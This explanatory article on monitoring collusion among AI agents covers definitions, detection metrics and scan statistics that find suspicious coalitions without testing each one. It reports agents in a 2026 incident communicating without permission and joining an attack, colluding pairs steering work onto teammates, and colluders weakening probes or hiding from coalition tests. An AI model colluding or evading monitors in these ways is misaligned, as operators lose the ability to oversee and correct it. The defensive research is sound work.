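# Counting the coalitions a population of AI agents could form, and whether their number makes collusion impossible to monitor

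## Agents, coalitions and what a collusion monitor must decide

An AI agent is a running copy of an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as executing code, searching the web or writing to other agents. Companies now run hundreds or thousands of agents at once, and some of these may work together against the wishes of the people who launched them. Collusion monitoring is the attempt to find such groups. A population of n agents can form 2^n − n − 1 different groups of two or more, which is more than a million for only 20 agents. Does that number make collusion impossible to monitor, especially when the agents are copies of one model and can exchange messages?

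Real populations are much larger than 20. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, which it meant to isolate from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them communicated without permission, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### One model, many instances

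A model is a fixed set of numbers, called weights, produced by training. An instance, or agent, is one running copy of the model with its own context (the text it has received and written so far), memory and task, so two instances with identical weights can hold quite different information. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026) points out that instances have contexts that do not overlap and share no memory, and that many exist only briefly, to do a subtask without knowing how it fits into the wider work. A large population of agents may contain very few models. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents behind the attack that grew out of the July communication were instances of a single research model.

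Instances with separate contexts can act together through messages or through their shared weights. A message may go directly from one agent to another, pass through a third, or sit somewhere that many agents can read and write. Shared weights let instances coordinate without any contact, because instances that face similar prompts tend to make similar choices. In game theory, an option that separate parties converge on without communicating is called a focal point, or Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a textbook case in which two agents who cannot communicate each pick a number from 1 to 100. The rules favour no number, but some numbers stand out, and those that stand out to one instance of a model will usually stand out to another. In the coordination games of *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), copies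 of a language model agreed with each other more often than people did.

Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, measured this. Copies of a model took a quiz and could leave answers on a shared wiki that had no search function and no list of pages, so a copy could find another's note only by typing the page's exact title. Nobody told the copies which title to use, or even that the other quiz-takers were copies. Copies of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B chose one form of title 76.4% of the time and another 23.6%. Two of them choosing independently therefore pick the same title with probability 0.764² + 0.236², or about 0.64. For two copies of the Chinese model Qwen3-8B the figure is 0.30, and for one copy of each model it is 0.054. Both routes are at work in this game, since shared weights lead copies to the same title and the page then carries the message. Shared weights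 may also make messages easier to read. METR noticed that agents often immediately understood messages that seemed too terse to understand, and suggests that they shared context because they were instances of the same or similar models.

### What counts as collusion

A coalition is any set of two or more agents, whether or not they do anything together. In a large population, almost none of the coalitions act together. A coalition colludes when its members communicate, directly or indirectly, and then act together against what the operator intends. The operator is the company or person that set the agents to work. Researchers have not agreed on this definition, and they differ mainly over whether colluders must profit and whether they must communicate.

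An influential definition from 2023 puts profit at the centre. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, treat the agents as players in a repeated game, each with only a partial view of what is going on and each with a utility, a number for how well things turn out for that player. Take some baseline way for all the players to behave, π, and an alternative, π′. Let C be a group of at least two colluders and V a separate, non-empty group of victims. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if

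U^j(π′) > U^j(π) for every colluder j in C, and U^i(π′) < U^i(π) for every victim i in V.

It is strongly collusive if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own behaviour. The definition leaves out secrecy and intention, on the grounds that the harm is the same without them.

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, think the 2023 definition still relies on intention. Applying it requires knowing each agent's utility, and it is unclear whether a language model has coherent utilities. Its fixed lists of colluders and victims are also a problem, since an agent may change roles during a run. In their main example, the July incident, the damage fell on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets, and no agent was obviously a victim. Even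 if Hugging Face were counted as another player, the incident would not fit the requirement that every colluder gains, because METR describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

Rose and colleagues propose a replacement with two conditions. First, all members of the group must have exchanged information with one another by the time in question, whether directly, through intermediaries or by observing each other's past actions. Second, all members must take a harmful action consistent with those communications, and the people running the system, not the agents, decide what is harmful. An earlier version also required causation, meaning that the agent would not have taken the harmful action without the relevant message. They dropped this condition because checking it requires re-running history with the message removed, which a monitor usually cannot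 do. Without it, the definition may catch agents that talked to each other and then misbehaved for unrelated reasons.

This is the more practical of the two definitions for monitoring, since an observer can look for communication and harmful acts in the records without a theory of what the agents want. But it leaves out cases where two instances do the same harmful thing because they have the same weights, with no information passing between them. Rose and colleagues class this as coordination and reserve the word collusion for cases with communication. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) includes tacit coordination without direct communication in its definition, but requires secrecy and a benefit at the expense of others. An operator may well be just as concerned about harmful coordination without communication, and a monitor that checks only messages would miss it.

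All of these lines are harder to apply because operators want most of the coordination among their agents. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes a Claude instance directing subagents that are also instances of Claude, sending them instructions much as an operator or user would. Such a team has the same weights, a stream of internal messages and a common goal, as does a group of colluders, but the team has permission to coordinate. Tan and colleagues included one sentence in their quiz prompt against sharing answers or using those of others, because passing answers on would otherwise be teamwork. Training can also encourage teamwork, and one researcher told METR that the agents in the July incident had in certain cases learned to collaborate.

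Reading the messages does not always help either. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, gave two agents in a larger team a private channel and compared what they wrote with what they did. In one exchange between agents with no instruction to collude, an agent claimed a high-priority job that suited its skills and proposed that the two avoid duplicating work, as agents might in ordinary teamwork. When the prompt did ask the pair to favour itself, one agent suggested that they keep nudging the others towards the heavy jobs. Adding the channel between uninstructed agents raised the pair's advantage over its teammates in 11 of 19 models, but the messages' collusion score, graded from 0 to 5 by a language model, rose by a point or more in only 2. Eleven out of 19 is weak evidence by itself, because a channel with no effect would raise the advantage in about half the models by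 chance. Nakamura and colleagues also found the opposite mismatch, which they call "collusion on paper", where agents planned to collude in their messages and then often picked ordinary actions.

### Three tasks and three costs

For a monitor, finding collusion can mean deciding that some coalition is colluding, identifying its members, or ruling out collusion by any coalition.

To decide whether any coalition is colluding, a monitor needs a single yes-or-no answer about the whole population. Rose and colleagues write this as a choice between two hypotheses. Let ρ(G) be 1 if group G colludes and 0 if it does not. The null hypothesis is that ρ(G) = 0 for every possible group, and the alternative is that ρ(G) = 1 for at least one. They treat identifying the group as a separate question. Their method aims at the yes-or-no answer, which is enough to justify pausing a run.

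To shut down only the colluding agents, the operator must identify them. There are as many possible answers as there are possible coalitions, and *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* lists this attribution problem among the field's open challenges. Researchers often avoid it. The audits of Nakamura and colleagues, for example, take the coalition's membership as known and measure only how much it gained or how much damage it did. A partly right answer is still useful, because an investigator who has correctly identified one of five colluders can read that agent's messages.

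Ruling out every coalition is the hardest of the three, and it takes more than a monitor that raises no alarm. If a monitor catches three quarters of the collusion in its tests, the lack of an alarm in a new case is only weak evidence that no agents are colluding. Claiming that none are requires knowing that the monitor would have flagged any plausible coalition, including small ones, cautious ones and ones unlike anything in the test set.

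The number of coalitions could increase the work each of these tasks takes. A monitor might have to run many tests, which are separate checks on single coalitions, such as reading everything the members wrote or repeating the agents' task without them. Testing every possible coalition is called exhaustive screening. The monitor might also need more computing time to get an answer from data it already has. For example, a program might compare a million candidate groups using one set of records, with no further contact with the agents.

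Finally, a monitor that picks the most suspicious of many coalitions needs stronger evidence than one that checks a single coalition chosen in advance. If one person tosses a coin ten times and gets ten heads, the coin looks suspect, because a fair coin does this about once in a thousand attempts. But if a thousand people each toss a fair coin ten times, the chance that at least one of them gets ten heads is about 62%, so finding one who did is weak evidence of a biased coin. Similarly, the most suspicious of many coalitions may look suspicious only by chance.

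The number of tests, the computing time and the evidence required do not have to rise together. Suppose a formula finds the most suspicious coalition without examining the others. The number of tests and the computing time both shrink, perhaps to almost nothing, but the analyst still has to allow for the enormous number of coalitions from which that one was selected. Showing that exhaustive screening would take longer than the age of the universe therefore does not, by itself, establish whether the data contain enough evidence. Conversely, an analyst with plenty of evidence cannot use it without a feasible way to search it.

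### How to measure a monitor

Most monitors score each case and flag it when the score passes a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases that the monitor flags, and recall is the share of collusion cases that it flags. A false alarm is also called a type-I error, and a missed collusion case a type-II error. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both recall and the false-alarm rate, so a recall figure means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

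Suppose a monitor scores nine runs of a multi-agent system. The five honest runs score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and the four with collusion score 4, 6, 7 and 9. With the alarm set at 5.5, the monitor flags one of the five honest runs and three of the four collusion runs, so its false-alarm rate is 20% and its recall is 75%. With the alarm set at 8.5, there are no false alarms, but recall drops to 25%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random collusion case higher than a random honest one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Pairing each of the five honest runs with each of the four collusion runs gives 20 pairs. The collusion run that scored 4 is higher than three honest runs, those that scored 6 and 7 are higher than four each, and the one that scored 9 is higher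 than all five. The collusion run therefore has the higher score in 16 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80.

A monitor can have a good AUROC and still fail in use. If all nine scores fell by 3 points, as might happen if the agents moved to a new kind of task, the order of the runs would not change and the AUROC would still be 0.80, but an alarm left at 5.5 would catch only one of the four collusion runs. Rose and colleagues cite later work by Das and colleagues (2026) that found a similar problem with activation probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state instead of its text. When colluding agents knew they were being monitored, the probes mostly kept their ability to rank cases, but recall at a fixed threshold could fall sharply.

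The number of false alarms also depends on what the monitor counts as a case. In the nine runs above, a case was a whole run. A monitor that scores agents one by one, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, will wrongly flag about 100 of 10,000 honest agents, which a team of investigators could perhaps work through. If it instead scores every coalition that 20 honest agents could form, it will wrongly flag more than 10,000 groups at the same rate.

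## How many coalitions are possible, and the cost of testing each one

Forming a coalition from n agents means deciding whether each agent is in or out. That makes n decisions with two options each, so there are 2^n possible results. One result leaves every agent out, and n results include only one agent. A coalition needs at least two members, so the number of possible coalitions is 2^n − n − 1. For four agents this is 16 − 4 − 1 = 11: six pairs, four triples and the full group.

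Each new agent slightly more than doubles the number of possible coalitions. Every earlier coalition can form with or without the new agent, and the new agent can also pair up with each of the earlier agents. A fifth agent therefore raises the count from 11 to 2 × 11 + 4 = 26. Going from 20 agents to 30 multiplies it by about a thousand.

Most possible coalitions contain about half the population, because picking one at random amounts to tossing a coin for each agent. With 100 agents, more than 96% of the coalitions have between 40 and 60 members. Only about 79 million, out of more than 10^30, have five members or fewer.

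The number is larger still if several coalitions may be active at once and an investigator wants to know exactly who works with whom. *Learning Coalition Structures with Games* (2023) describes such an arrangement as a partition, in which every agent belongs to exactly one group, possibly a group of one. The number of partitions is called a Bell number. Five agents have 26 possible coalitions and 52 partitions, ten have 1,013 and 115,975, and 20 have roughly a million and about 52 trillion. A monitor that only has to decide whether anyone is colluding needs to consider only the possible coalitions, because finding one active coalition is enough.

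### Reed's law and its critics

The same count became famous in an argument about the value of the internet. Metcalfe's law, named after Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, holds that the value of a communications network grows with the square of the number of users, because n users can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. David Reed, a technology consultant and former chief scientist at the software company Lotus, thought that this left out groups. Mailing lists, chat rooms and auction sites let any set of users get together, and as Reed, in *That Sneaky Exponential*, an essay that first appeared in 1999, pointed out, n users have 2^n − n − 1 such sets. Reed wrote the total value of a network as

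a·n + b·n² + c·2^n,

where the first term is the value of services that each user enjoys alone, such as news, the second comes from pairs, and the third comes from groups. However small c is, the third term eventually overtakes the others. Reed (2001), in *The Law of the Pack*, a short article in the *Harvard Business Review*, rounded the number of groups to 2^n and named the result Reed's law.

To estimate the value of the groups from their number, Reed had to assume that the value of a possible group depends little on the size of the network. Most possible groups never meet, but Reed argued that they still have value because people pay for the option of a connection as well as for its use, which is why there is a market for phones that can only call the emergency services. Reed also conceded that users' money and attention grow only in proportion to n, so groups, pairs and broadcasts have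 to compete for them.

Critics accepted the count of possible groups but rejected using it to measure a network's value. Kling (2000), in *Meetings, Centralized Management, and Reed's Law*, noted that if a possible group were worth as much as a possible conversation, groups would dominate any network of five or more people. Five people can form 26 groups but only 20 conversations, even if a call from X to Y and a call from Y to X count separately. Yet conference calls had not taken over the telephone network. Evslin (2005), in *Bubble 2.0*, tried to keep the formula's results reasonable in a spreadsheet by setting c to 10^−200, but c·2^n is still below 1 for 664 users and above 50 billion for 700. Any positive c only delays the point at which each new user doubles the value of the whole network.

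In *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law*, Odlyzko and Tilly (2005) considered even n² too generous as an estimate of a network's value and proposed n log n, which grows only a little faster than n. In a 2006 follow-up with Bob Briscoe in *IEEE Spectrum*, quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Reed's Law*, they observed that under Reed's law, adding 10 people to a network of 50,000 would make it a thousand times as valuable. They still agreed with Reed that forming groups has value.

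Nobody can belong to that many groups. In a network of n people, each member is in 2^(n−1) − 1 of the possible groups, or about half of them. With only 20 people, that is 524,287 groups per person. A user called grimmelm made this objection on the discussion site MetaFilter in January 2001, two hours after a post by rodii (2001), *Reed's Law*, asked for help understanding the idea. Evslin added that groups overlap and differ in value. Two groups with nearly the same members may be worth little more than one.

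AI agents also have limited attention. An agent can read and write only so much, so it can take an active part in only so many coalitions. If each of 1,200 agents were active in at most ten, they would hold at most 12,000 memberships between them. Each coalition needs at least two members, so no more than 6,000 could be active. The number of possible coalitions is therefore a poor guide to how much collusion will happen or how much damage it will do.

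But this helps a monitor less than it helped Reed's critics. Reed was adding up the value of groups, and the critics could ignore a group that never forms because it adds little or nothing to the total. A monitor does not know in advance which groups have formed. It may be looking for a single coalition among 10^361 possible ones, and the search looks hopeless because nearly all the others are innocent.

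Evslin's remark about overlap is more useful to a monitor, which rarely has to tell apart groups that differ by one agent. If a coalition has 12 members and a monitor flags 11 of them, it has picked the wrong coalition from the full list, but investigators would still find the result very useful.

Reed also used the formula to explain why networks gain from merging, and the same arithmetic shows how much isolation helps a monitor. Two separate populations of 10 agents have 2 × 1,013 = 2,026 possible coalitions between them. Connecting them raises the number to 1,048,555. An operator who split 1,200 agents into 150 isolated teams of eight would have 150 × 247 = 37,050 possible coalitions to monitor. This works only if the teams stay isolated, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart in the July 2026 incident.

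### What exhaustive screening would cost

Exhaustive screening tests each coalition once. For six population sizes, the table lists the number of tests, the time they would take at a billion tests a second, and their total cost at one cent a test.

| Agents | Pairs | Triples | All coalitions | Time at a billion tests a second | Price at one cent a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 11 | 11 billionths of a second | $0.11 |
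| 8 | 28 | 56 | 247 | 247 billionths of a second | $2.47 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 | 0.001 seconds | about $10,500 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 | 1,073,741,793 | 1.1 seconds | about $10.7 million |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 4 × 10^13 years | about $10^28 |
| 1,200 | 719,400 | 287,280,400 | about 1.7 × 10^361 | about 5 × 10^344 years | about $10^359 |

Many experiments on collusion use populations near the top of the table. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees of three to eight agents in which the monitor does not know how many members collude. They include the case of a single rogue agent but exclude the case in which the whole committee colludes, which leaves 2^n − 2 possibilities, or 254 for a committee of eight. A laptop could go through all of these in an instant. The group that communicated without permission in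 July 2026 was the size shown in the bottom row, and it had more than 10^350 times as many possible coalitions as the laboratory committees.

At a billion coalitions per second, testing every possible coalition takes about a second for 30 agents and about 37 years for 60. For 89 agents it takes longer than the universe has existed, and for 100 it takes thousands of times that long. Faster computers help little, since doubling the speed allows only one more agent to be covered in the same time, and a machine a million times as fast allows only 20 more.

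A billion tests a second is realistic only if each test is a small calculation on numbers already in memory. If a language model has to read what a group's members wrote, one cent per test may be too low, especially since a typical coalition includes half the population. If each test reruns the agents' task without the group, it could cost as much as the original run. At these prices, testing every coalition is affordable for perhaps 20 agents and would be hard to afford for 30.

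Testing is much cheaper if the operator cares only about small coalitions. At one cent per test, testing every pair among 1,200 agents costs $7,194, and testing every triple costs about $2.9 million. But the number of groups grows quickly as the size limit rises. The same population has about 1.6 × 10^24 groups of exactly ten, and testing them all would take around 50 million years at a billion tests a second.

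The volume of data is a separate difficulty, and it grows much more slowly than the number of coalitions. If each agent writes about the same amount, doubling the population doubles the text to read but roughly squares the number of coalitions. An operator can handle the extra text with a bigger monitoring budget, at least for a while, but no budget can keep up with the growth in coalitions.

### From the count to intractability

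These figures suggest an argument that collusion in a large population is impossible to monitor:

1. A population of n agents has 2^n − n − 1 possible coalitions.
2. Any of these coalitions could be the one that colludes.
3. To rule out collusion, a monitor must run a separate test on each coalition.
4. Every test costs at least some fixed amount of time or money.

The work needed to rule out collusion among n agents therefore grows at least as fast as 2^n, and nobody can do it for more than a few dozen agents.

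The number of possible coalitions is a matter of arithmetic, and every test takes some resources. Collusion requires communication, so some coalitions might be excluded because their members have no way of reaching each other. In a population where every agent can read the same shared files, that is a weak reason to exclude any. Assuming that any coalition could collude, the argument that there are too many to monitor depends on whether each one needs its own test.

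Ruling out collusion among n agents takes all 2^n − n − 1 tests if each test is positive only for the exact set of colluders, and negative even for a group that contains all the colluders and one innocent agent. Suppose a monitor has tested every coalition but one, and all the results are negative. The monitor would see the same results whether nobody was colluding or the untested coalition was, so it has to run the last test as well.

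Testing coalitions in a clever order does not help, because each negative result rules out one coalition and gives no information about which of the others is colluding. Random sampling does not help either. If the colluding coalition is equally likely to be any of those that 30 agents could form, a million different tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Guessing a password is hard for the same reason, because a guess with one wrong character gets the same error message as a guess with ten.

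Few real tests of collusion give information about only one coalition. Suppose agents A and B collude, and the monitor reads everything that A, B and C wrote. C is innocent, so the group is not the exact coalition, but the monitor may well notice what A and B are doing. Even a reading that turns up nothing is useful beyond this group, because A's messages are part of the evidence on every coalition that includes A, or about half of all coalitions. The argument that there are too many coalitions to monitor depends on the unstated assumption that testing one gives no information about any other.

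Monitoring can require far fewer tests if one test can cover many coalitions. A test that responded to any group containing the coalition would need only one run, on the whole population, to show whether anyone was colluding. Computing time can also fall if each agent has a suspicion score and a group's score is a simple combination of its members' scores. Sorting the agents may then be enough to find the highest-scoring group. Mohsin and Rahman adapted methods of this kind to coalitions of unknown size.

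Navigation software also exploits shared information. Suppose a driver has to get from the north-west corner of a city grid to the south-east corner, 20 blocks east and 20 blocks south, and traffic makes some blocks slower than others. If the driver only ever heads east or south, there are 137,846,528,820 possible routes. A program can find the fastest without listing them all. It works outwards from the start and records the fastest time to each crossing. The driver can reach a crossing only from the north or the west, so the program takes the fastest time to each of those two neighbours, adds the time for the block in between, and keeps the smaller total. The grid has 840 blocks, so finding the fastest route takes about 840 additions.

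The shortcut works because routes overlap. Once the program has calculated that one way of reaching a crossing is slower than another, it can discard every route that begins the slower way. One comparison near the start may eliminate billions of routes. There may be just as many password guesses, but they don't overlap in this way.

This does not prove that there is a shortcut for coalitions. Some searches stay slow even though their candidates overlap. For example, the possible round trips through a long list of cities are also routes on a map, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest one. A search with many candidates can be easy or hard, so an argument for intractability needs a premise about the tests as well as the count.

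Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, makes an intractability claim on other grounds. One theorem states that detecting manipulation by coalitions of three or more language-model agents is NP-hard. A fast detection method would therefore also give fast methods for a huge family of problems with no known fast method, including the round trip. Guo supports the theorem by sketching a reduction from 3-SAT, a puzzle about finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions.

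A population of n agents contains only about n³/6 triples. At a billion tests a second, a computer would check all 287 million triples in a population of 1,200 in about 0.3 seconds. If a monitor can check one triple quickly, it can check them all reasonably quickly. Any hardness at size three must therefore come from something other than the number of subsets, such as the difficulty of checking even a single triple. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, and Guo reports that a detection program without guarantees was right 94.2% of the time on a set of standard coalition games.

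Research on learning coalition structures shows that coalitions don't each need their own test. A platform, such as an auction site, designs games for all the agents to play and observes their moves. Agents in a coalition play for their joint benefit, so they sometimes make moves that independent agents would not, and one well-chosen game can test for many possible coalitions at once. According to *Deviate or Not* (2024), the best algorithms need a number of games proportional to n log n to identify every coalition among n agents, even if the platform gets only one yes-or-no observation from each game.

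A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possibilities that remain, so the 115,975 partitions of ten agents require at least 17 games in the worst case. This is still far fewer than the 1,013 tests needed to check each coalition separately. For 1,200 agents, n log n is about 12,000 (with logarithms to base 2), while exhaustive screening would need 10^361 tests. *Deviate or Not* still considers n log n rounds prohibitive for large real systems, and tries to reduce the number by letting the platform observe which agents deviated. The method also relies on coalition members playing the test games as a coalition, but AI agents that are trying to hide could play as if they were independent when they suspect a test.

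## Searching all coalitions by scoring agents one at a time

In the coalition-learning games, the platform needs a new round of play for every answer. A monitor that already has a suspicion score for each agent can find the highest-scoring of all possible coalitions without further observation. The score tends to be higher when the agent colludes. It might come from an activation probe, a language model that reads the agent's messages, or a count of forbidden actions.

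Mohsin and Rahman put their scores on a common scale by subtracting the average score of normal messages and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out those scores are. A score of 3 is then three standard deviations above the average for normal messages. An agent that acts many times gets many scores, and the monitor has to combine them into one. Rose and colleagues compare two extremes. The agent's highest score is the best summary if colluders act rarely but conspicuously, while the sum of its scores works better if they collude almost constantly and each act leaves only a faint trace.

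### The best group of a given size

Suppose five agents, A to E, have scores of 2.1, 1.8, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.5, and the monitor wants the pair with the highest total. Of the ten possible pairs, A and B is the best, because any other pair leaves out an agent who scores higher than one of its members, and swapping that agent in raises the total. For example, replacing D with B improves the pair A and D. The same argument works for any group size and any population. The best group of ten among 1,200 agents consists of the ten highest scorers, so the monitor can ignore the other roughly 10^24 groups of ten.

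Rose and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this group is also the one that the evidence favours most. They measure evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are if a stated coalition colludes than if nobody does. Their Theorem 6.2 assumes that scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation σ, and that collusion raises the average score of every member by the same unknown amount. The normal level is also unknown, so each group gets the values of both that fit it best. For a group of k agents out of n, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

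k(n − k)D² / (2nσ²),

where D is the average score of the members minus the average score of everyone else, or zero if that is negative. (Logarithms of ratios are natural logarithms throughout.) For a fixed k, the only part of D that differs from group to group is the sum of the members' scores, so the k highest scorers have the largest ratio.

In the main experiments, two of four agents collude. For this case, the theorem gives a simple rule, called Deception Split, which subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest and raises an alarm if the difference is large enough.

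The search is even shorter if collusion shows in only one member of the coalition. The likelihood ratio then depends on that agent's score and not on who its partners are, so all coalitions that include the agent tie. Rose and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the best of the tests that take the maximum over coalitions uses only the highest score in the population. They call this test Peak Suspicion. It can detect collusion and identify one suspect, but it gives no information about the rest of the group.

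### Comparing groups of different sizes

A monitor rarely knows how many agents are colluding. It can find the highest-scoring group of each size by sorting the agents once, but it still has to compare a group of two with a group of 40. Comparing average scores doesn't work, because no group can have a higher average than the top scorer alone. Comparing totals favors large groups, because every agent with a score above zero raises the total, even if the evidence against it is weak.

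Mohsin and Rahman use a contrast between the group and everyone else. For a group C in a population A, it is

S(C) = (average score in C − average score outside C) / √(1/|C| + 1/|A∖C|),

where |C| is the number of agents in the group and |A∖C| the number outside it. The divisor allows for chance. Averages over few agents vary more than averages over many, so a small group needs a wider gap to get the same S. If all the scores were independent and had a standard deviation of 1, the divisor would be exactly the standard deviation of the gap.

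For the five agents above, the calculation takes four lines:

| Size | Best group | Average inside | Average outside | Gap | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.10 | 0.35 | 1.75 | 1.57 |
| 2 | A, B | 1.95 | −0.13 | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 1.40 | −0.35 | 1.75 | 1.92 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | 1.00 | −0.50 | 1.50 | 1.34 |

The monitor selects A and B. Five agents can form 30 groups that leave at least one agent outside, counting groups of one, and all 30 were candidates. The 26 groups not in the table needed no calculation because each has a lower total than the table's group of the same size.

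A and B also have the widest gap in this example, but the divisor can change which group ranks first. Suppose six agents score 4, 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0. The top scorer alone has the widest gap, 3.2, compared with 2.67 for the top three. After division, the top three rank first, with 3.27 compared with 2.92, because three high scores are less likely to be a fluke than one.

Rose and colleagues arrive at the same ranking from the likelihood ratio. When the group's size is unknown, they compare k(n − k)D² across sizes. Since n is the same for every group, the group with the largest S has the largest value. If σ is 1, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is S²/2. For A and B that is 2.60, so the scores are about 13.5 times as probable with these two colluding as with no collusion, when the unknown averages are set to fit each case best. The only difference between the two searches is that Rose and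 colleagues start from groups of two, while Mohsin and Rahman also allow a lone rogue agent.

With 1,200 agents, sorting takes roughly 12,000 comparisons. The monitor then goes down the list, adding one agent at a time to a running total and computing S at each step, which gives 1,199 values. An ordinary laptop can do all this in a fraction of a second. Nearly all of the work is now in obtaining the scores, and that work grows in proportion to the number of agents.

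The contrast cannot find a coalition that includes every agent, because there are no outsiders to compare with. It also weakens as a coalition approaches the whole population. If all but one of 1,200 agents collude, the average outside the group is a single agent's score.

### Scan statistics and the linear-time condition

Epidemiologists faced this search before AI researchers did. An outbreak may raise the number of fever cases in several districts, and nobody knows in advance which ones. In 1997 the statistician Martin Kulldorff proposed a scan statistic, which gives each region of the map a score based on a likelihood ratio and takes the highest score. He developed the first versions of *SaTScan*, a program for such scans, at the US National Cancer Institute (NCI). NCI lists checking whether reported disease clusters are statistically significant among the program's uses.

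Kulldorff kept the search short by considering only circular regions. A map with N locations has about N² different circles centred on a location, compared with 2^N subsets. But a scan over circles may miss an outbreak that spreads along a river. Agents have no natural map, so a monitor that considered only a few convenient kinds of coalition could easily miss the real one.

The restriction to circles is often unnecessary, as Neill (2012), in *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection*, showed. Let F(S) be the score of a subset S, and suppose some rule ranks the N locations from R₁, the most suspicious, to R_N. Neill's condition is

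max F(S) over all subsets S = max F({R₁, …, R_j}) over j = 1, …, N.

The best subset always consists of the top k locations in the ranking, for some k. Neill calls the method linear-time subset scanning because only N subsets need a score once the locations are ranked. One of the data sets recorded emergency visits for coughs and shortness of breath in 97 zip codes of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Scoring every subset for a single day of data would have taken more than 10^20 years. The ranked search took about 0.04 seconds and is guaranteed to find the same answer.

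Neill also proved that the condition holds whenever a group's score depends only on its size and on the sum of one number per member, and never falls when that sum rises. The proof swaps a lower-scoring agent for a higher-scoring one. Mohsin and Rahman's contrast meets this requirement because the total over all agents is fixed, so a higher sum inside the group means a lower sum outside. The shortcut still works if an analyst subtracts any penalty that depends only on size, for example to stop large groups from winning merely because there are so many of them.

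Some useful scores fail the swap test but still meet the condition. Suppose a monitor counts suspicious messages, and agents differ in how many they would send by chance. One agent sent 10 when the monitor expected 1, and a second sent 100 when the monitor expected 50. One score Neill studies is C log(C/B) + B − C, where C is the group's actual count and B is its expected count (the score is zero if C is not above B). Ranked by the ratio of actual to expected messages, the first agent is well ahead, with 10 against 2. But the second has the higher score, 19.3 against 14.0, because its 50 extra messages are stronger evidence than the first agent's 9. The best group of one is therefore the second agent, not the top-ranked one.

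Even so, the best score for a group of any size can be reached by taking agents from the top of the ranking. The two agents together score 25.6, more than either alone, and they are the top two. To prove this in general, Neill supposes that the best group includes one agent but leaves out another with a higher ratio. Either removing the first or adding the second then gives a score at least as high. Repeating this step leads to a group made up of the top-ranked agents.

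### Adding up the evidence for each agent

The contrast compares agents with one another. A monitor that knows what honest and colluding agents' scores usually look like can instead judge each agent separately. For each score, it calculates the log likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the score is for a colluder than for an honest agent. If scores are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so a coalition's log likelihood ratio is the sum of its members' log likelihood ratios.

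The coalition with the largest sum includes exactly the agents with positive log ratios, since adding an agent with a negative log ratio lowers the total. The monitor can therefore find it without comparing coalitions of different sizes. This is Mohsin and Rahman's second scan. If a coalition must have at least two members and fewer than two agents have positive log ratios, the monitor picks the two agents with the highest values.

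Suppose honest scores average 0, colluders' scores average 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A score of x then has a log ratio of 2x − 2, which is positive above 1, halfway between the two averages. For agents A to E, the log ratios are 2.2, 1.6, −1.4, −2.4 and −3.0. The monitor again names A and B, whose log ratios add up to 3.8, a likelihood ratio of about 45. The contrast gave 13.5 for the same pair because it estimates both averages from the five scores.

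Relying on the extra knowledge makes the method more fragile. Suppose the agents move to a new kind of task that raises all five scores by 1, while the colluders stay the same. The contrast doesn't change, because the averages inside and outside the group rise equally. But the log ratios all rise by 2, so C's becomes positive, and the monitor now names A, B and C with a total of 8.4. However, the log ratios can in principle reveal a coalition of the whole population, which the contrast cannot, though Mohsin and Rahman exclude that case.

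### Averaging over every coalition

Both scans report the best coalition. A monitor that only has to decide whether anyone is colluding could instead combine the evidence for all coalitions. Rose and colleagues do this with a weighted average of the coalitions' likelihood ratios. They suggest giving each coalition the same weight, 1/(2^n − n − 1), when there is no reason to favour some over others.

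The average seems to require every coalition's ratio, since none can be skipped as a loser. But if scores are independent, ordinary algebra adds them all up at once. Write L_i for the likelihood ratio of agent i. For two agents,

(1 + L₁)(1 + L₂) = 1 + L₁ + L₂ + L₁L₂.

Each bracket offers a choice between 1, which leaves the agent out, and L_i, which puts it in. Multiplying out n brackets therefore gives 2^n terms, one for every subset of the agents, and each term is the likelihood ratio of its subset. The term 1 belongs to the empty set and the single L_i belong to agents on their own. Removing these leaves the coalitions:

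sum over all coalitions = (1 + L₁)(1 + L₂)…(1 + L_n) − 1 − (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_n).

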